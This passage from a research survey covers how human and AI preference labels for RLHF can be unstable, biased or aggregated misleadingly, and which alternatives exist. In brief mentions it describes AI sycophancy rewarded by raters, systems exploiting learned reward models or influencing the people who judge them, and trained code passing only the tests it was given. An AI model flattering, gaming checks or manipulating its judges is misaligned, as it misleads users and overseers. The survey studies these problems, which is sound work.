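Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91 percent across the thirteen models for which this test was sound. A judge may remember its choice and still abandon it, so checking that it remembers wouldn't make it reliable. But nobody normally argues with an AI judge that labels pairs automatically.

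Wu's third experiment tested how much wrong labels damage a reward model. He swapped the winner and loser in a random share of Anthropic's labels, trained reward models on the result, and measured how often they picked the preferred answer in test pairs he had left unchanged. This measure can miss the damage, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 90 percent of the original labels favour A over B. The table shows what happens as more labels are swapped at random.

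| Labels swapped | Labels favouring A | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Swapping 20 percent of the labels more than halves the difference in reward, but answer A still scores higher, so a test that checks only which answer ranks first would not detect the change.

Wu's results followed this pattern. Swapping about 16 percent of the labels halved the average difference in reward in the smaller of his two reward models, and swapping about 33 percent halved it in the larger. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

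A developer can make up for a smaller difference in reward by training harder, so a smaller difference is not always harmful. To see whether the damage mattered, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to pick the best answer to each, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. The more labels he had swapped, the less the picks improved on random ones. With 50 percent swapped, they were no better than random, although the damaged reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

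The effect also depended on which labels Wu swapped. When he swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest differences in reward, the smaller model reversed about 40 percent of its preferences on the test pairs. When he swapped the 30 percent with the largest differences, it reversed 23 percent. The way of asking is also most likely to change people's answers on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group he chose, which real raters who are unsure about a pair don't do, so the experiment doesn't measure how bad real labels are.

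### Judging the outcome or the decisions

Two raters who want the same thing can still give opposite labels if they compare behaviour in different ways, especially when they see only part of a longer task. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied three models of how people make these comparisons in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

The partial return model assumes that people add up the reward collected in each clip. The regret model assumes that they judge how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. The change-in-expected-return model assumes that they add what a clip earned to what can still be earned afterwards, and compare the total with what could be expected at the start. This model gives the same preferences as the regret model unless chance affects what happens. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move,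 gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. It starts ten moves away, so driving straight there would earn 40 points. In one clip, the van makes three moves away from its destination to collect two coins. In another, it makes three moves towards the destination.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Most it can still earn | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins | −1 | 37 | 36 | 4 |
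| Driving straight | −3 | 43 | 40 | 0 |

Someone judging by partial return prefers the coins, because −1 is better than −3, while someone judging by regret prefers the direct route. With these numbers, the Bradley–Terry formula gives 88 percent of labels favouring the coins under partial return and 2 percent under regret.

A developer who assumes the wrong model will misread honest labels. If raters judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, he will conclude that the direct clip earned 4 points more. Both clips contain three moves, so he must infer that each coin is worth −2. He will then train the van to avoid coins, although the raters like them.

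Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could change how people compared clips from a game. They first taught everyone how the game awarded points, so any change in the labels was unlikely to come from different goals. Displaying each clip's partial return or regret moved people's choices towards the preference model based on that number. Teaching people to calculate the number also moved their choices towards that model, with ten people in each group.

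Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them slightly towards regret, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with random events, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried one question meant to move people towards regret and another meant to move them towards change in expected return. Neither had a significant effect in the intended direction, and the second moved people significantly towards regret instead.

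People trained to judge by partial return kept doing so in a new game, but people trained to use regret showed no clear change there, perhaps because the calculations had tired them. Without any training, people's choices were already closer to regret than to partial return.

These results help explain some inconsistent labels. A rater might know what she wants and still change her answer when the question changes, because she thinks it is about something else. But the results also show that developers can train people to give labels that fit a formula. Consistent labels from these raters may then reflect the training rather than what the raters would have considered important without it. The models usually agree on single chatbot replies, so the problem matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

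### What a better model of noise can do

Developers can keep a rater who wavers, since she may have a weak but real preference, without assuming that all raters are equally reliable. Horter and colleagues gave each label its own β, and a developer can give each rater her own in the same way. Someone who clicks at random will end up with a β near zero, so her labels will have almost no effect on the rewards. The developer doesn't need to know whether she was careless or had no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of response need different treatment, and that some inconsistency is biased in one direction. Their objection is serious, although their evidence of bias is weak.

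This approach fails when people firmly disagree. Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer formal answers and 40 percent always prefer casual ones. If the developer fits a single reward for everyone, the best fit gives the 40 percent a negative β, which describes people who know which answer is better and reliably choose the other, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner. To represent them fairly, the developer needs more than one reward.

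Errors that raters share are harder to remove. If raters tend to favour the answer on the left, a developer can vary the order and subtract the effect, but this works only for influences the developer has thought of. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest one that few have considered, the strain of reading distressing material for hours, though they present this as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it. Suppose rested raters split evenly between a comforting answer and a plain one, while strained raters choose the comforting one 70 percent of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the comforting answer wins 60 percent of the time and gets a reward about 0.4 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias.

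Average preferences can be stable even when individual raters' preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where advertisements should appear in chatbot answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves matched with a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on who happened to take part. But a large enough sample would also give a stable average if a tenth of raters had firm preferences and the rest answered at random, and a bias shared by all the raters would appear in both halves.

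People's general wishes also seem to last. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 people who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier and showed them what they had written about how an AI system should behave. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made some edits when given the chance. This agreement may overstate how stable their preferences were, since the choice blindness experiments found that people readily endorse a statement when told it is their own.

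Kirk and colleagues found better evidence by using the old ratings to train two versions of a small language model. One was trained on everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each person. The participants compared these with the original model and with one that had written information about the user, without knowing which was which. After one reply from each, they picked the personally adapted version 31.8 percent of the time, the version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 percent, the original 22.0 percent and the one with written information 17.7 percent. If the ratings had been mostly random, training on them could hardly have produced a model that the same people preferred two years later.

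The small gap between the two trained versions also suggests that most of what the model learned was common to many raters. Part of what it learned was a preference for longer replies. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of winning by about 1.57, and the trained versions wrote longer replies. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, much of the advantage of training on everyone's ratings disappeared. The trained versions were also more sycophantic, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers adjusted for length. A rater's preference for long or flattering answers can last for years, so that rater could pass every test of consistency.

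## Asking differently and relying less on preference, 2022 to 2026

Consistency tests can detect when raters click carelessly or have no opinion, though not when they have a lasting taste for flattery. The tests are therefore useful on either view of the rater. The view that preferences are manipulable also supports larger changes, such as no longer treating some labels as preferences.

### Repeated questions and better-informed raters

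Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build such tests into their datasets, then discount answers from people with no opinion, rewrite questions that people misunderstand, and train on the rest.

Repeating ten comparisons isn't enough for a developer to exclude most random clickers without also losing many people with weak preferences. Suppose each rater judges ten comparisons twice, and the developer keeps only the raters who make the same choice both times on at least eight of them. Someone who clicks at random will pass about 5 percent of the time, but someone with weak preferences, who repeats 70 percent of her choices on average, will fail about 62 percent of the time.

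Developers more often ask several people once than one person twice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), researchers had three to five people judge each pair of answers and encouraged them to search the web. The researchers then averaged the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This should remove many careless mistakes, but it can also remove real disagreement. Suppose five raters give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where a positive score favours answer A. The three closest scores average 1.67, so the final label is 2, even though two of the five raters clearly preferred B.

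Some of that disagreement is worth keeping. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disputed pairs from two datasets and found that raters sometimes differed because an error was hard to spot, a problem that more time or a search engine could fix. But they also differed over layout, personal taste and which of two refusals was better, and more information won't make people agree about those.

The way raters read may offer an easier clue to their uncertainty. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked raters' mouse movements as they compared answers. Raters reread an answer in about half of the comparisons, usually the one they went on to choose, but rarely looked back at the request. Agreement between raters tended to be higher when they reread and lower when they took a long time to read. A developer could use slow judgements to find pairs that need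 a second look, though slowness doesn't show whether the rater was confused or the pair was close.

### Pooling people who want different things

Even raters with firm preferences can produce a misleading reward if they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the standard they applied. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

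Suppose including the information leaves the well-off 80 percent of students 1 point worse off each, because it wastes their time, and the others 20 points better off each. The average gain is 3.2 points per student. But 80 percent of the labels count against including it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

The result can be stranger with more than two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels and that all pairs of options are equally likely to be compared. The table adapts an example from their paper to ten raters and shows how much each one values three answers.

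| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One rater | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Answer A has by far the highest average value, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B gets the highest reward, because nine of the ten raters prefer it to C. They prefer it by only 1 point, but each of those preferences counts as much as a preference by 8 points.

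If nobody had seen C, A would have scored higher than B. Adding C, which few people want, therefore reverses the order of A and B. The developer decides which answers raters see, so it has some control over the result even when every preference is stable and every label is honest. It can also leave out an answer people would have liked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raters can't choose a viewpoint that never appears among the options.

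Raters may also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the six raters who love A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's share of wins falls from 65 to 35 percent and A comes first. To plan this, raters would need to know roughly how others were voting. Paid raters seldom know that, but an organised group of users might.

The fitted reward will rank options by their average value if hidden differences affect every option in the same way, as when each rater adds the same kind of random error to every answer. In general, though, comparisons don't contain enough information to recover average values. Suppose everyone values A at 0, while half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1. B is then better than A on average, but it would be worse if the two halves valued it at 1 and −3. The labels split evenly in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which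 option is better on average.

It is not obvious that developers should maximise average value anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing one person's gain with another's always needs a moral justification, which the mathematics of utility can't provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count limits these people's influence, which is good if they are fanatics but bad if they are students who can't afford college.

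### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. A large σ means that the answer's value depends heavily on something the model can't see. It doesn't mean that the developer has too few labels, and it won't shrink to zero as more arrive.

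They tested this on requests from Anthropic's dataset, with half the labels based on which answer was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. They left out which standard applied to each label, and had GPT-3.5 relabel part of the data so that the standard couldn't be inferred from the request. When a reward model learned from one kind of label, the text of the answers explained 77 to 89 percent of the variation in its rewards. When it learned from both, the figure fell to 53 percent, so the method detected that information was missing.

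They then tested reward models on 187 requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of cases. A second model predicted the probability of each of ten possible scores. It favored the harmful answer in 32 percent of cases when the researchers used its average score, but in only 13 percent when they used the bottom 1 percent of its predicted range. The improvement came from using that range to be cautious about disputed answers. The second model was almost as good as the ordinary one at judging helpfulness.

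That caution is more appropriate for harmful instructions than for unwelcome truths. Suppose a frank reply has a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 because some users resent it, while a bland reply has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The bottom 1 percent of values fall below about −1.33 for the frank reply and −0.70 for the bland one, so a cautious developer would train the chatbot to be bland. The distribution also doesn't show why an answer's value varies, since two groups that firmly disagree can produce the same spread as one group whose members keep changing their minds.

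### Whether reflection finds a preference or makes one

A developer who thinks people construct preferences when asked might try to improve the conditions for doing so. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a way to use reflection in training. A language model discusses examples of an AI system's behaviour with a person, and another model then uses the conversation to judge new examples on that person's behalf. In studies with 30 people, the method predicted their judgements 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a similar method without reflection.

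The two papers explain the benefit differently. The earlier paper says people report their preferences more accurately, which assumes they already have them. The later paper says preferences are "rarely pre-defined artifacts waiting to be extracted" and that in new situations people form them by reflecting. Better predictions can't show which explanation is right, because a person's later answers should match a preference that reflection uncovered and also, at least for a while, one that it created.

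A better test would be for a developer to randomly assign people to discuss either accuracy or kindness first, then ask everyone to compare the same answers. If 70 percent of those who discussed accuracy first chose the blunter answer and only 45 percent of the others did, the conversation must have helped shape their preferences. If both groups chose it equally often, people might have found what they already wanted, or the conversation might have swayed different people in opposite directions and the effects cancelled out.

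Groups raise the same problem. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in which a language model read people's opinions on a political question, drafted a statement the whole group might accept, and revised it after members criticised it. Group members preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and were less divided afterwards. They may have discovered that they already agreed, or a well-written compromise may have changed their minds.

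A created preference isn't necessarily worse. Someone who has weighed the arguments about assisted dying for an hour has a better claim to be heard than someone who clicked after ten seconds, even if she had no opinion when she started. The objection is that whoever designs the hour gains influence over her. This is especially serious when she reflects with a language model, since such models can persuade people when instructed to. Reflection also takes longer. If it takes 20 minutes and a simple comparison takes 2, people can make only a tenth as many judgements in the same time.

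Another approach is to ask raters where their judgements come from. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) calls this reflexive annotating and finds that fixed identity categories sometimes hid what raters themselves thought relevant, such as their profession or experience. A nurse's reason for disliking a piece of medical advice is useful to a developer. But people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so the developer should check the nurse's reason against her other labels.

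### Asking again after the consequences

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users to judge an answer when they get it and again after they have seen its results. This would help in the case of the woman who chose the warm reply to her business plan. If she lost money because of a flaw the chatbot didn't mention, her second rating would probably be lower. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes judging a course of events partly by whether the person endorses it afterwards.

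Later judgements benefit from hindsight, but the system has also had longer to influence them, and users it has misled may still believe it. Relying only on later judgements also comes close to using the "final reward" objective, which lets a system influence the person who judges it.

Labels collected before a system exists can't be influenced by that system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) fairly criticises current methods for fixing a snapshot of preferences that doesn't update after release. A developer who updates the snapshot with users' ratings gets newer information, but the finished system could have influenced those ratings.

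As a compromise, a developer could compare ratings from regular users with ratings from similar people who have never used the system. If only the regular users came to prefer the system's style, the developer could investigate before training on their ratings. But people who already liked the style may have chosen to use the system more. To rule that out, the developer would have to assign access at random, which would be slow and expensive.

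### Principles, rubrics and checked rewards

Developers can also replace many preference labels with judgments based on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises answers according to these principles, then uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic used this method for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents that set out how their models should behave.

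Human judgement still plays a part when people write the principles and when a model applies them. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the designers' preferences guide the choice of principles, while the model's understanding of a word like "harmful" comes from the human writing it was trained on. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but it can be biased. In a variation called collective constitutional AI, members of the public choose the principles. This gives more people a say, but their answers can also depend on how the questions about principles are worded.

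A rubric breaks a judgement into criteria that an AI judge can check separately. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer that gives the right dose in plain language gets 7 points, and one that gives the right dose and says when to see a doctor gets 8. If plain language were worth 4 points, the first answer would win 9 to 8. Raters no longer choose between whole answers, but someone still has to decide how many points plain language should get.

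When a computer can check an answer, the reward need not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025, by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programs that passed tests. It avoided learned reward models for this because a system can learn to exploit their mistakes, but still used them for helpfulness and harmlessness, which have no simple check. Even a checked reward depends on someone's choice of what to check. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs that passed two easy tests, the programs often failed the remaining tests.

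In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) suggests asking raters "what is wrong with this?" instead of "which is better?" He argues that what people like depends on countless interacting details, while errors such as a false fact or a contradiction can be identified and checked separately. Each new prohibition also rules out more bad answers without letting earlier ones back in. Cheng ran no experiments, but he cites research in which training that only penalised wrong reasoning did about as well on mathematics as standard methods.

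The suggestion is attractive for factual errors, because a rater who has to name a mistake must at least look for one. But the evidence from mathematics doesn't show that raters can find errors in subjects they don't know. Prohibitions also aren't enough on their own, since an empty reply contains no false facts. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences. He overstates his case in saying that no amount of preference data could prevent sycophancy, since Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that preference training reduces it when corrections earn high enough rewards. He also cites Claude's lower sycophancy as support, although Claude 1.3 did very badly in one of Sharma and colleagues' tests.

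### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use preference labels as information but would stop treating preferences as the goal. They accept that learned rewards can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. An assistant that helps someone with everything for years is different, because that person's preferences will change.

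If a user changes her mind because she has learned something, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. But if her values change, the assistant can't use better information to decide which set of preferences to serve, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that it needs a standard from outside her preferences. They propose the norms of its role, or what a good assistant would do.

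They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume what a user wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It respects the user's values even when they conflict with the user's immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also takes other people's interests into account. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably claim the right to veto this.

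In the case of the woman with the business plan, a developer would ask raters which reply a good adviser would give, rather than which one they would enjoy. The chatbot would then tell her about the plan's flaws, though her wish for encouragement would still affect how it did so.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that the social role of AI systems is underspecified, and so are the norms of honesty that depend on it. A lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client, provided she doesn't mislead the court, while we expect more openness from a financial adviser. A chatbot may act as adviser, tutor and friend within an hour. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the question of whether norms that developed between people suit AI systems at all, even if users apply them out of habit.

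Another difficulty is who decides a system's norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate them, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that they should be based on fair deliberation. But then developers have to ask people again. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that current methods treat deep moral commitments and superficial tastes alike, and adds that values can be unstable and hard to elicit. Asking people to apply a vague standard such as "be a good assistant" could produce answers as changeable as asking them "which do you prefer?"

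Role norms still seem an improvement where people share a reasonably clear idea of the role. If a rater is mistaken about what a good doctor would say, other people can show her why. Role norms help less with a poem, where the user's taste is most of what matters and is hard to change by argument.

### What the rater is there to do

Coyne distinguishes three reasons a designer might follow a rater's judgement. The rater may be extending the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time for. She may be giving evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. Or she may have some authority of her own to decide, as a member of a representative group of citizens might.

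Coyne focuses mainly on disagreement between raters, but the distinction also helps with a single rater who changes her answer. The table uses his examples.

| The rater's role | Question | If she changes her answer | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | One answer departs from what the designer wants | Overrule her or give clearer instructions |
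| Giving evidence of a fact | Is this dose of medicine correct? | One answer is wrong | Look it up or ask an expert |
| Giving evidence of a community's views | Are these song lyrics offensive? | She may be a poor guide, or opinion may be unsettled | Ask more people, in several wordings |
| Exercising authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | She may have reconsidered, as she is entitled to | Make sure she can decide freely and with the facts |

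If raters only extend the designer's judgement, it doesn't matter whether they have stable preferences of their own. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT in 2022 wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them. A rater without opinions could do this job well if she understood the instructions. But the designers' judgements would have to be stable, and developers seldom test whether they are.

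An unstable answer deserves less weight as evidence of a fact. Individual wavering matters less when the goal is to measure a community's views, because the average can still be stable. But if 60 percent call the lyrics offensive under one wording and 40 percent under an equally fair one, the developer should report the range, because the community may have no more precise opinion.

Removing inconsistent raters may be sensible when they are supplying evidence but unfair when they are representing the public, since we don't take away someone's vote because she voted differently last time. Coyne makes a similar point about removing raters who disagree with the designers. A company that did so and then said the public had decided would be avoiding responsibility for its own choices.

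Developers often don't tell raters whether to apply company policy, their own views or their community's standards. OpenAI's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably interpret this in any of the three ways. If she switched between them from day to day, she would seem to have no stable preference, when the real problem was the unclear question. Coyne recommends using separate questions, raters and checks for separate qualities, which would cost more. The developer would also have to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne acknowledges that people could settle this in any of the three ways too.

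Influence also matters differently in each role. If a chatbot persuades a rater that a wrong dose is safe, a pharmacist can correct the label. If it persuades members of a public panel to support letting it take sides in politics, there may be no correct answer to check their decision against. The panel's authority depends partly on how its members reached their view, so that authority would be weaker if they had reached it by talking to the chatbot, even if they all gave the same answer a year later.
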